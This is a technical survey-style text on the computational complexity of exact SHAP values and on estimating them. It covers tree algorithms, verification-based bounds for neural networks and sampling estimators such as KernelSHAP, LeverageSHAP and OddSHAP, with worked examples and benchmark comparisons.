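Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. One half of the proof is short because the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

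The other half shows how a few averages can replace the whole list of coalitions. Take the toy model from earlier, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero. Keep each feature at 1 with probability p and otherwise set it to 0. The average output is 2p + p². But this random process also produces each coalition of size k with probability p^k · (1 − p)^(3−k), so if V0 to V3 are the total values of all coalitions of each size, then

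2p + p² = V0·(1 − p)³ + V1·p(1 − p)² + V2·p²(1 − p) + V3·p³

Four different values of p give four equations, and solving them gives V0 = 0, V1 = 2, V2 = 5 and V3 = 3. These match the sums in the earlier table of eight coalitions. The Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size, so the totals by size are enough to compute a score. To score one feature, the analyst finds the totals once with that feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. For 20 features, that takes 40 averages per score instead of a million coalition values.

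This only helps if the averages are easy to compute. For a linear regression, the average output is the output at the average input, and the Shapley value of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For a decision tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of passing each test on the way, so the average output is a sum over leaves. The averages are just as easy to compute for ensembles that add up trees.

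Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. With large weights, the output is almost 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold and almost 0 when it doesn't, so the average over all inputs is nearly the share of subsets of the weights whose sum exceeds the threshold. Comparing the averages for thresholds just below and just above half the total gives the number of subsets that split the total equally. Computing the average is therefore at least as hard as counting these equal splits, which makes it #P-hard. The same difficulty applies to neural networks with sigmoid units, because a single such unit is a logistic regression.

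Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression, even though it is one of the most readable models in statistics. This result applies to the predicted probability, so in practice one can explain the log-odds instead. The log-odds are the model's output before the logistic curve is applied. They are a weighted sum of the inputs, so their exact Shapley values follow from the linear formula.

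### How filling in removed features changes the difficulty

Computing Shapley values is equivalent to computing a model's average output when the features are independent. With conditional replacement, Van den Broeck and colleagues found that computing Shapley values is hard even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. The problem stays hard when the distribution consists only of the rows of a dataset, although averaging a model over those rows is trivial.

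Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared conditional replacement with marginal replacement and with a single fixed baseline. Together with the earlier results, their findings give the following picture when the replacement values come from a dataset:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Hard |
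| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For the models in the top row, choosing marginal over conditional replacement makes an intractable problem tractable. No choice in the table does this for neural networks. The proof for a fixed baseline uses voting games. Suppose three parties have two votes each, a fourth has one, and a majority needs four. The fourth party never changes the result, because any two of the others already have four votes and any one of them plus the fourth has only three, so its Shapley value is zero. Deciding whether a party is powerless is known to be hard in general. Marzouk and colleagues build a sigmoid network that reproduces any given voting game, with one input per party, so exact Shapley values for the network would show which parties are powerless.

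The second row may surprise people who use random forests. Shapley values are tractable if the forest outputs the average of its trees, but not if it outputs only the winning class. The proof starts with a logical formula made of m clauses, all of which must be true. It turns each clause into a small tree that votes 1 when the clause holds, then adds m − 1 trees that always vote 0. Class 1 then wins only if every clause tree votes 1, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula is NP-hard. As with logistic regression, analysts can avoid this problem by explaining the score before the model turns it into a decision.

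### Width matters more than depth

Exact Shapley values are easier to compute for some neural networks than for others. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) looked for the property that causes the difficulty by studying binarized networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either −1 or +1. Each neuron effectively counts how many of its inputs match a pattern and switches on when the count reaches a threshold R.

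The problem is NP-hard even when such a network has only one hidden layer, but keeping the network narrow helps. For a network with at most W neurons per layer, their algorithm's running time contains the factor R^W and otherwise grows only polynomially with the number of layers and features. Roughly, the factor comes from reading the features one at a time while keeping a running count for each neuron. With W neurons and about R possible counts each, there are R^W combinations to track.

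If R is 10, five neurons per layer give 100,000 combinations, which is feasible, but 50 neurons give 10^50. So exact values can be computed when both the width and the thresholds (the paper's measure of sparsity) are small, however deep the network is. Ordinary networks have layers hundreds or thousands of neurons wide and weights that aren't limited to two values, so this result doesn't make exact values feasible for them.

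### What hardness does not rule out

NP-hardness describes the worst case across a class of models. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method computes exact Shapley values for every sigmoid network, but a particular network may still be easy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, make the same point about NP-hard problems generally. Solvers for one large family of these problems, mixed-integer linear programs, have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware, and many problems that were once impractical to solve now take minutes.

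These results also concern exact values and mostly leave approximation open. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) is an exception. It shows that even for models that output 1 when at least one of several lists of conditions holds, no fast randomised method can guarantee a score within a fixed percentage of the true one, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. This guarantee is very demanding because the method must distinguish a score of exactly zero from a tiny one. Sampling can provide a much weaker guarantee, that each score is within, say, 0.01 of the truth, which is enough for most purposes.

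### Why decision trees are an exception

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Popular packages such as XGBoost add up the predictions of hundreds or thousands of trees. Since Shapley values are additive, the analyst can compute them for each tree separately and add them up. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) goes further and treats every path from the root to a leaf separately.

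This greatly reduces the work because reaching a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. In a tree of depth 10, that is at most ten features, even if the table has 100 columns. Each leaf therefore has at most 1,024 distinct coalitions to consider, rather than about 10^30.

The analyst doesn't have to list even those. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the example of a patient aged 35, with a sugar level of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The baseline is age 60, sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. One leaf adds 4 to the output if age is below 55, sugar is at least 75 and cholesterol is below 210. The patient passes the age test and the baseline fails it, so age has to be present. The patient fails the sugar test and the baseline passes it, so sugar has to be missing. Both cholesterol values pass, so cholesterol makes no difference. The model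 therefore reaches this leaf whenever age is present and sugar is missing, and in no other case.

In the Shapley formula, the features arrive in random order. If age arrives before sugar, age switches the leaf on and adds 4, then sugar switches it off and subtracts 4. If sugar arrives first, the leaf never switches on. The two orders are equally likely, so this leaf gives age a score of 2, sugar −2 and cholesterol 0.

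In general, suppose a leaf worth w needs a set of a features to be present and b others to be missing. It switches on only if all a features arrive before any of the b, which happens in one out of C = (a + b)! / (a! · b!) arrangements. The last of the a features to arrive gets the credit, and each is equally likely to be last, so each scores w/(a·C). By the same reasoning, each of the b features scores −w/(b·C). For the product x2·x3 in the toy model, a = 2 and b = 0, so the rule gives 0.5 to each factor, as before.

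The original TreeSHAP algorithm, by Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, uses the same structure but needs no background rows. Instead it uses the number of training rows that passed through each branch, which tree packages usually store. It works like this:

1. Start at the root with all coalitions at once.
2. When the tree tests a feature, send the coalitions that contain it down the branch that the explained input takes. Send the coalitions without it down both branches, in proportion to the training rows that went each way.
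3. Along the path, record what share of the coalitions of each size is still flowing. A single total would not do, because the Shapley weights depend on size.
4. At each leaf, compare the flow with and without each feature on the path, multiply the difference by the leaf's value, and add the result to that feature's score.

Doing this separately for every coalition would take on the order of T·L·2^d steps, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in a tree. TreeSHAP takes on the order of T·L·D² steps, where D is the depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 10, TreeSHAP needs about 100 million steps. Lundberg and colleagues report that it explains a prediction from such a model with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

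The result is exact only for TreeSHAP's own value function. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that Lundberg and colleagues were wrong to present TreeSHAP as the conditional version of SHAP, and that no repair can make the algorithm compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems can also be solved in polynomial time. Weighting branches by training rows is a reasonable way to fill in missing features, but it generally gives different scores from averaging over a background dataset. Speeding up the algorithm can also introduce rounding errors. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that Linear TreeSHAP, which replaces the factor D² with D, is numerically unstable.

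Computing Shapley values with a background dataset used to require processing every pair of explained row and background row. Nadel and Wettenstein avoid this by grouping rows that pass and fail the same tests on a path through the tree. They explained 3 million rows against 5 million background rows, or 15 trillion pairs, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes. However, their method needs a preparation step that grows as 3^D, where D is the depth of the tree. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, reduced this to 2^D, which made exact values possible for trees up to depth 21. The computation still grows exponentially, but with the depth of the tree rather than the number of features, and most people keep their trees shallow.

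All of these methods need access to the tests and leaves inside the model, so they do not work with query access alone. Some analysts train trees to imitate another model and run TreeSHAP on them, but the scores describe those trees rather than the original model.

### Bounding many coalitions at once

Neural networks have no leaves to sum over, so exact methods traditionally evaluated every coalition. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriSHAP, which evaluates groups of coalitions together. The method uses techniques from neural network verification, a field that develops proofs about what a network can and can't output.

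The method defines a group of feature subsets by fixing some features as present and some as absent and leaving the rest open. For each group, it computes lower and upper limits on the network's output by letting every open feature range between its real value and its background value, then working out layer by layer how far the output could move. A short formula gives the group's total Shapley weight, which is used to convert the limits on the output into limits on the scores. If the limits on the scores are too far apart, the method picks an open feature and splits the group in two, with the feature present in one half and absent in the other. A group needs no more splitting once its lower and upper limits coincide.

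This saves work in the toy model, where adding x2 to a coalition contributes 1 if x3 is present and 0 if it isn't. Before any split, the contribution lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and so does the score of x2. Splitting on x3 creates two groups with half the weight each. The contribution is 1 throughout one group and 0 throughout the other, so the score is exactly 0.5, and the method never has to split on x1. A linear model needs no splits, because each feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. Networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, so a group that falls within one linear piece needs no further splits.

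Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimised program that lists all coalitions. They used small networks, 100 background rows and a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the median time for one prediction. "Within 10%" means every score is known to within ±10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or passed the ten-minute limit.

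| Dataset | Features | Listing all coalitions | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
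| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Listing every coalition was faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features, then ran out of memory. Because the limit was memory rather than time, VeriSHAP's gain in exact values, from 2^20 coalitions to 2^25, is less impressive than it looks. The listing program made about 12 million model calls a second on the German dataset. At that speed, a version that processed coalitions in smaller batches would finish 25 features in about five minutes, close to VeriSHAP's 316 seconds, although the larger Auto network would slow it down.

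VeriSHAP's limits on the scores are the bigger achievement. Listing all coalitions of the 60 Sonar features at the same speed would take about 300,000 years, but VeriSHAP bounded every score to within 10% in 13 seconds. Limits that wide are still loose for ranking features, because if 60 scores of the same sign add up to roughly the network's output, the average score is below 2% of it. In a separate run on one Sonar input, the limits narrowed to 1.1% after 400 seconds.

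VeriSHAP also failed to find useful limits on three datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. The networks for the first two had eight and four neurons per hidden layer, while the Sonar network had 32, so neither the number of features nor the size of the network predicts success. Success depends on how complicated the network's behaviour is between the input and the background. On the Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues tried single hidden layers of up to 32,768 neurons, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, probably because the networks had all learned much the same function. Switching to the smooth tanh activation, which has no linear pieces, raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds. Users can tell early when the method is likely to fail, because the width of the first limits strongly predicts how many groups it will need.

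Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten 2 into an 8-by-8 grid and measured how each of the 64 regions affected a network's score for the digit 4. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, even though there are more than 10^19 coalitions of regions. The network's output was constant across large groups of coalitions, so VeriSHAP could handle each group without evaluating its coalitions one by one.

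The choice of baseline probably helped. The digits sit on a black background, and removing a region meant setting it to zero (black), so removing a blank region changes nothing. If half the regions are blank, only 2^32 of the 2^64 coalitions, or about four billion, produce different images. VeriSHAP split at most about two million groups, so many of the remaining differences must also have had little or no effect on the network's output. A grey baseline would eliminate the saving from blank regions, because removing one would change the image.

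## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets

Most coalitions barely affect the scores on their own, so an analyst who accepts a small error can leave out nearly all of them. Sampling methods differ in which coalitions they evaluate and how much information they get from each.

### Permutation sampling

Because the Shapley value is an average over random orders of arrival, the simplest estimator averages over a few orders instead of all d! of them:

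1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Evaluate v for the empty coalition.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, evaluating v after each.
4. Credit each feature with the change that followed its arrival.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's changes.

In the toy model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, adding the features in the order x1, x2, x3 takes v from 0 to 2, then 2, then 3, so their scores are (2, 0, 1). The reverse order takes v from 0 to 0, then 1, then 3, which gives (2, 1, 0). Averaging the two gives the exact Shapley values, (2, 0.5, 0.5). The average from two independently drawn orders would be wrong half the time, when both orders put x2 on the same side of x3.

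The changes along any order add up to v with all features minus v with none, so efficiency holds however few orders the analyst draws. Each feature's score, however, is an average over the sampled orders and varies from sample to sample. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that the standard deviation of such an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders, and one more correct decimal place takes 100 times as many. In the toy model, a single order scores x2 as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging over 100 orders reduces it to 0.05, and averaging over 400 reduces it to 0.025.

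Each new order adds d − 1 coalitions, since all orders share the empty and the full one. For 20 features, 100 orders require 1,902 coalitions, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact answer. The number of orders needed for a given error depends on how much a feature's effect varies from order to order, not directly on d. If the output is a probability, adding a feature can change it by at most 1, so with 10,000 orders the standard deviation of every score is at most 0.01. With 100 features, that requires at most about 990,000 coalitions, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for the exact answer.

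### Using each coalition for every feature

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out that permutation sampling uses each coalition's value to score at most two features. These are the feature just added to the coalition and the one added next. With 100 features, evaluating a coalition adds nothing to the other 98 scores.

One way to use every sampled value of v for every feature is to compare the weighted average of v over coalitions that contain feature i with the average over those that don't. Witter and colleagues call this maximum sample reuse (MSR). Its noise depends on the size of v, while the noise in permutation sampling depends on the difference in v between neighbouring coalitions. If a model predicts house prices around $300,000 and a feature contributes $5,000, chance differences between the two groups of coalitions can easily hide that contribution.

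KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their SHAP paper, gets around this problem with the weighted regression that Williamson and Feng later used for refitted models. The regression approximates v by a formula that simply adds up one score per feature:

v(S) ≈ v(none) + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

The scores are the ones that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(|S|) · [ v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ ]²

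over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, subject to the condition that all d scores add up to v(all) − v(none). For a coalition of s features, the weight is

w(s) = 1 / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

It isn't obvious that this regression should return Shapley values, since v is rarely a simple sum. The reason is easiest to see by comparing two features, i and j. Setting the derivatives of the weighted error to zero gives

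φᵢ − φⱼ = d · Σ w(|T| + 1) · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ]

where T runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives a sum of the same differences, each with the weight |T|! · (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. Substituting w shows that the two weights are equal. The regression therefore gets the gap between every pair of features right, and the condition on the total fixes the rest.

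For the toy model, the six middle coalitions all have weight 1/6, and the best fit is (2, 0.5, 0.5). This fit predicts 0.5 instead of 0 for x2 alone, and 2.5 instead of 2 for x1 and x2 together, but these errors cancel out in the scores.

They cancel only when the regression includes all the coalitions. KernelSHAP evaluates m of them, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to w, and solves the regression on those. If the analyst draws only x1 alone and x2 alone, the solution is (2, 0, 1). Interactions cause this error. If a model's v really is a sum, KernelSHAP is exact once it has enough different coalitions to solve for d scores.

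### Why the smallest and largest coalitions count most

With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten. Most of this gap comes from C(d, s), because every size gets an equal share of the Shapley weight and there are only 20 coalitions with one feature but 184,756 with ten. Coalitions that lack one feature have the same weight as those with only one. They also give the most direct evidence about the missing feature, because the change in value when it is removed is exactly what it adds to all the others.

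The factor s · (d − s) further favors the smallest and largest coalitions. Together, the coalitions of size 1 have about five times the total weight of those of size 10. As a result, about 30% of KernelSHAP's draws go to the 40 coalitions that contain either one feature or all but one. Many of those draws are repeats, so the standard software evaluates every coalition of a given size when the budget allows and uses the remaining draws for other sizes.

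This extra tilt belongs in the regression, but it is a poor guide to which coalitions to evaluate. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced it with the leverage score, a standard measure of how much one data point can affect a regression. A coalition of size s separates s · (d − s) pairs of features, with one member of each pair inside and the other outside. For 20 features that is 19 pairs at size 1 and 100 pairs at size 10. So a middle-sized coalition has a small weight but bears on many more comparisons. Its leverage is the product of the two:

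w(s) · s · (d − s) = 1 / C(d, s)

Sampling in proportion to leverage means picking a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal chance, then picking a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, the smallest and largest sizes together then receive about 11% of the draws instead of 30%. Musco and Witter's method, LeverageSHAP, samples this way and also pairs coalitions and avoids repeats.

They proved that sampling a number of coalitions roughly proportional to d · log d is enough for the regression to come within a chosen percentage of its best possible fit. The error in the scores also depends on how far v is from a sum of separate effects, so the guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions. Lundberg and Lee published KernelSHAP in 2017, but it had no comparable guarantee until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate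 Shapley Values* (2025).

In tests on eight datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. On the Communities and Crime data, with ten coalitions per feature, the squared error divided by the squared size of the scores averaged 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. The square roots of these figures give errors of roughly 34%, 15% and 12%. The largest improvement therefore came from the optimisations that LeverageSHAP and the optimised KernelSHAP share, mainly pairing.

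### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of features the coalition lacks. In the toy example above, adding the complements of the two coalitions, x1 alone and x2 alone, changes the KernelSHAP solution from (2, 0, 1) to the exact Shapley values, (2, 0.5, 0.5). Evaluating a permutation together with its reverse has the same effect because the two pass through complementary coalitions.

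Analysts used pairing for years without a general explanation of why it works so well. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found one by splitting v into two parts. The odd part is half the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, so it changes sign when the two swap places. The even part is half their sum, so it is the same for both. For the toy model:

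| Coalition | v | Complement | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | x1, x2, x3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 | 2 | x2, x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 0 | x1, x3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | x1, x2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the amounts by which the odd part rises in going from no features to each feature alone, which are 2 for x1 and 0.5 each for x2 and x3.

The even part has no effect on any Shapley value. Suppose feature i joins a coalition S, and let T be all the other features outside S. The complement of S ∪ {i} is T, and the complement of S is T ∪ {i}. If v is even, the change when i joins S is therefore minus the change when i joins T. S and T have the same Shapley weight, because the features before i in a random order are as likely to be S as T. Every coalition without i can be paired this way, so the changes cancel.

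Pairing each coalition with its complement removes the part of a two-feature interaction that a sum can't represent. The product x2·x3 equals half of x2 + x3, minus one half if exactly one of the two features is present. Replacing a coalition with its complement doesn't change whether exactly one is present, so that term is even and drops out, leaving 0.5 for each feature. Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for any v without interactions among three or more features, once the sample has enough different pairs.

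Without pairing, the even part adds noise to the sample. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of calls, unpaired sampling would need at least about four times as many calls to match that accuracy. Unpaired sampling also did worse on every dataset in the ablation tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, although pairing can do worse in principle because m calls produce only m/2 independent pairs.

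### Adding interactions to the regression

PolySHAP reduces the remaining error by adding coefficients for groups of features to the regression, alongside the coefficient for each feature. A group's coefficient counts only when the whole group is present. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. On the toy model, the fitted coefficients would be 2 for x1 and 1 for the pair x2, x3, so x2 and x3 would each get 0.5.

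Fumagalli and colleagues proved that if the analyst pairs each sampled coalition with its complement, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as PolySHAP with all two-feature terms. Only terms with three or more features can then improve the estimates. In tests with paired sampling, PolySHAP with three-feature terms was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features.

It works less well with more features because the regression needs more coalitions than terms, and the number of terms grows quickly. Single features, pairs and triples add up to 1,350 terms with 20 features and 171,801 with 101. An analyst who can evaluate 10,000 coalitions can then include only a small fraction of the triples, so the improvement was modest on datasets with 60 or more features.

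### Correcting the errors of a fitted model

RegressionMSR, a method by Witter and colleagues, can fit any kind of model to the sampled coalitions, rather than only one with a fixed list of terms, provided that the fitted model's Shapley values are quick to compute. Tree ensembles are the natural choice. The trees are trained to predict v(S) from indicators of which features are present, so the original model can be of any kind.

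The trees won't match v perfectly, and their Shapley values alone would inherit the mismatch. Additivity provides a way to correct it. If g is the fitted model, then

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

The analyst computes the first term exactly and estimates the second with MSR. MSR was noisy because its error depends on the size of the function it is applied to, but here that function is only the leftover v − g. The trees would look more accurate than they are if the leftover were measured on their own training data, so the method splits the sample into ten parts, fits the trees on nine, measures the leftover on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once.

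The method is called TreeMSR when the fitted model uses trees. At 40 coalitions per feature on eight datasets, its average squared error was 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. It did worse than KernelSHAP with very small samples, where the trees had too little data to learn from. On the datasets with 30 or more features, the models being explained were random forests. Trees are good at approximating other trees, so these results may overstate how well the method works on other models.

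The correction makes the method consistent, meaning that its estimates equal the exact Shapley values once the sample includes all 2^d coalitions. KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP are also consistent. Without the correction, the Shapley values of the fitted trees are not consistent, because the trees may not fit v exactly even when the analyst has evaluated every coalition.

The correction can help even when there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all. In the benchmark that Fumagalli and colleagues ran for OddSHAP, adding it to the same kind of trees cut the squared error on a 101-feature dataset, which has 2^101 coalitions, from 5.3 to 0.56. Consistency guards against an error that more calls can't remove, but it doesn't make a small sample accurate. Plain MSR is consistent and also unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated runs, yet its squared error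 on the same data was 36.

### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, an estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on their result about odd and even parts, fits only the odd part of v. This requires building blocks that are themselves odd or even, and PolySHAP's are neither. Each of OddSHAP's blocks corresponds to a group of features T and equals +1 if a coalition contains an even number of features from T and −1 if it contains an odd number. Switching to the complement flips the sign when T has an odd number of features and changes nothing otherwise, so OddSHAP can leave out groups with an even number of features.

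That still leaves 166,650 groups of three among 101 features, so OddSHAP first looks for the important ones:

1. Draw coalitions in complementary pairs, with every size equally likely.
2. Fit boosted trees to their values and extract the strongest odd-sized interactions, using ProxySPEX, a method for finding interactions.
3. Run the weighted regression on the single features and the selected groups, with about one term for every ten coalitions.
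4. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted formula.

The trees only choose the terms here. The final regression is consistent whichever terms they choose, so a bad choice reduces accuracy but doesn't introduce a permanent error. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, there isn't enough data for the regression, and OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, explaining 30 predictions in each. The table shows results at about 100 coalitions per feature. The last column gives the mean squared error on Crime, the task with 101 features, where each method evaluated 11,126 coalitions.

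| Estimator | Average rank | Squared error on Crime |
|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| RegressionMSR with trees | 2.62 | 0.56 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 3.25 (four tasks) | – |
| Trees without correction | 5.00 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 2.7 |
| MSR | 7.75 | 36 |

On the Crime dataset, permutation sampling had about 21 times the squared error of OddSHAP. Its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so it would need roughly 230,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP's error.

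OddSHAP's advantage was much smaller on neural networks. In six of the eight tasks, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which again suits a method that uses trees to find interactions. The other two models were a language model that rates film reviews, with 14 words or word pieces as features, and an image classifier with 16 patches. On both, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP. OddSHAP still beat LeverageSHAP by a factor of 1.7 on the language model and 2.7 on the image classifier, compared with almost six on Crime.

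Another reason not to generalise from trees is the performance of a rival method in the same benchmark, which uses a fixed design of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. Its squared error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on a 30-feature task with boosted trees, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on the language model. Fumagalli and colleagues checked the interactions directly and found that those among many features were negligible in the trees but not in the neural networks.

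OddSHAP's own computation can also become a burden, because the number of regression terms rises with the number of coalitions. Ten times as many coalitions require about a thousand times as much work in the regression. The OddSHAP paper recommends capping the number of terms for large budgets.

### Checking the estimators on neural networks

Researchers usually test estimators on trees because TreeSHAP can compute the exact Shapley values. For neural networks, they could previously get exact values only for small inputs, by listing all coalitions. Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP, their exact method based on network verification, to compute them for larger inputs. LeverageSHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others, which was unexpected given the earlier results on tree models.

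This fits how TreeMSR works. The worse the trees approximate v, the larger the leftover and the error, because the estimate then relies more on MSR, the noisiest part of the method. The comparison doesn't show how OddSHAP would do on the same networks. Its regression should make it less dependent on the trees, but this is only a reasonable guess, because its own benchmark included just two small neural tasks. For a neural network whose interactions nobody has studied, LeverageSHAP is the safer default, and OddSHAP or TreeMSR is worth trying if the analyst has the resources to check the result.

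A single run of KernelSHAP or TreeMSR doesn't show how large its error is. One check is to repeat the estimate with new random coalitions and see how much the scores change. Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times, using the largest sample that fit in memory. On the 22-feature Mushroom data, the 100 runs took 346 seconds for KernelSHAP and 895 for TreeMSR, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds. On a 23-feature dataset, the times were about equal. Five or ten repeats would be enough to expose an unstable ranking, but an exact method may still be the better choice for small networks with 20 to 25 features.

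Repeating the estimate shows only the random part of its error. If uncorrected trees misrepresent v in the same way each time, the runs will give similar but wrong estimates.

### Newer estimators

Most of these methods decide how to draw coalitions before evaluating any. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces EASE, which uses the first 20% of its budget for a pilot sample. EASE fits a simple formula to the pilot values, finds the coalition sizes that the formula predicts badly, and draws mainly from those sizes afterwards. The final estimate is again a fitted model plus a correction for the model's errors. ShaplEIG, the Gaussian-process method by Rundel and colleagues, adapts after every coalition but needs far more computation between calls.

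Liu and colleagues tested EASE on six real tasks with up to 200 coalitions per feature, and it had the lowest error over most of that range. The improvement was clear on an image classifier and on two tasks that scored sources of training data rather than features. It was smaller on three random forests trained on tabular data, where RegressionMSR came close. A simple sum already described those forests well, so better sampling could reduce the error only slightly. The methods listed for comparison in their simulations include RegressionMSR and PolySHAP but not OddSHAP, so it remains unclear whether EASE or OddSHAP, the two newest approaches, is more accurate.

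*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, November 2026) starts from a different formula for the Shapley value. Suppose every feature except i is present with probability t, independently of the others. The Shapley value of i is the average difference i makes, averaged again over t from 0 to 1. In the toy model, x2 adds 1 when x3 is present, so its average difference is t and its Shapley value is 0.5. The method takes 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of t, samples coalitions of different sizes at each, and combines the results by numerical integration.

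They trained a new model for every coalition, so their tests concern refitting rather than explaining a fixed model. With 121 features, the method took 5 minutes with boosted trees and 28 minutes with a neural network. They judged the scores by removing the top-ranked features, retraining, and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. On one dataset, the method did better on this test than the exact Shapley values it estimates (0.0732 against 0.0700). Exact values have no estimation error, so a test on which an estimate can beat them can't measure that error. The results show that the method produces useful rankings quickly, but not that it estimates Shapley values better than LeverageSHAP or OddSHAP.

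### What an explanation costs after sampling

With 101 features, there are 2.5 × 10^30 coalitions to evaluate. LeverageSHAP reached its 12% error on the Communities and Crime data by evaluating ten coalitions per feature, and the OddSHAP benchmark used about 100 per feature. The table shows the time and cost of explaining one prediction at each of these counts, for a large model that takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent per call, with calls made one after another.

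| Coalitions per feature | Coalitions | Single baseline | 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 17 minutes, $1 | 28 hours, $101 |
| 40 | 4,040 | 67 minutes, $4 | 5 days, $404 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2.8 hours, $10 | 12 days, $1,010 |

For a small model that handles 10,000 rows a second, even the largest case in the table takes under two minutes, so sampling has largely solved the problem for such models. For a large model, running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost.

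The easiest way to save model calls is often to evaluate each coalition on a few randomly chosen background rows instead of all 100. This makes v(S) noisier but leaves more calls for other coalitions. Musco and Witter added noise to v in their experiments, and LeverageSHAP did at least as well as the KernelSHAP versions at low and moderate noise levels.

All these estimators also start from scratch for each prediction. Explaining 1,000 predictions with 100 coalitions per feature and a single baseline takes about 10 million model calls, which cost $10,100 at the same price. FastSHAP is one attempt to share this work across predictions, by training a network to output the scores directly.

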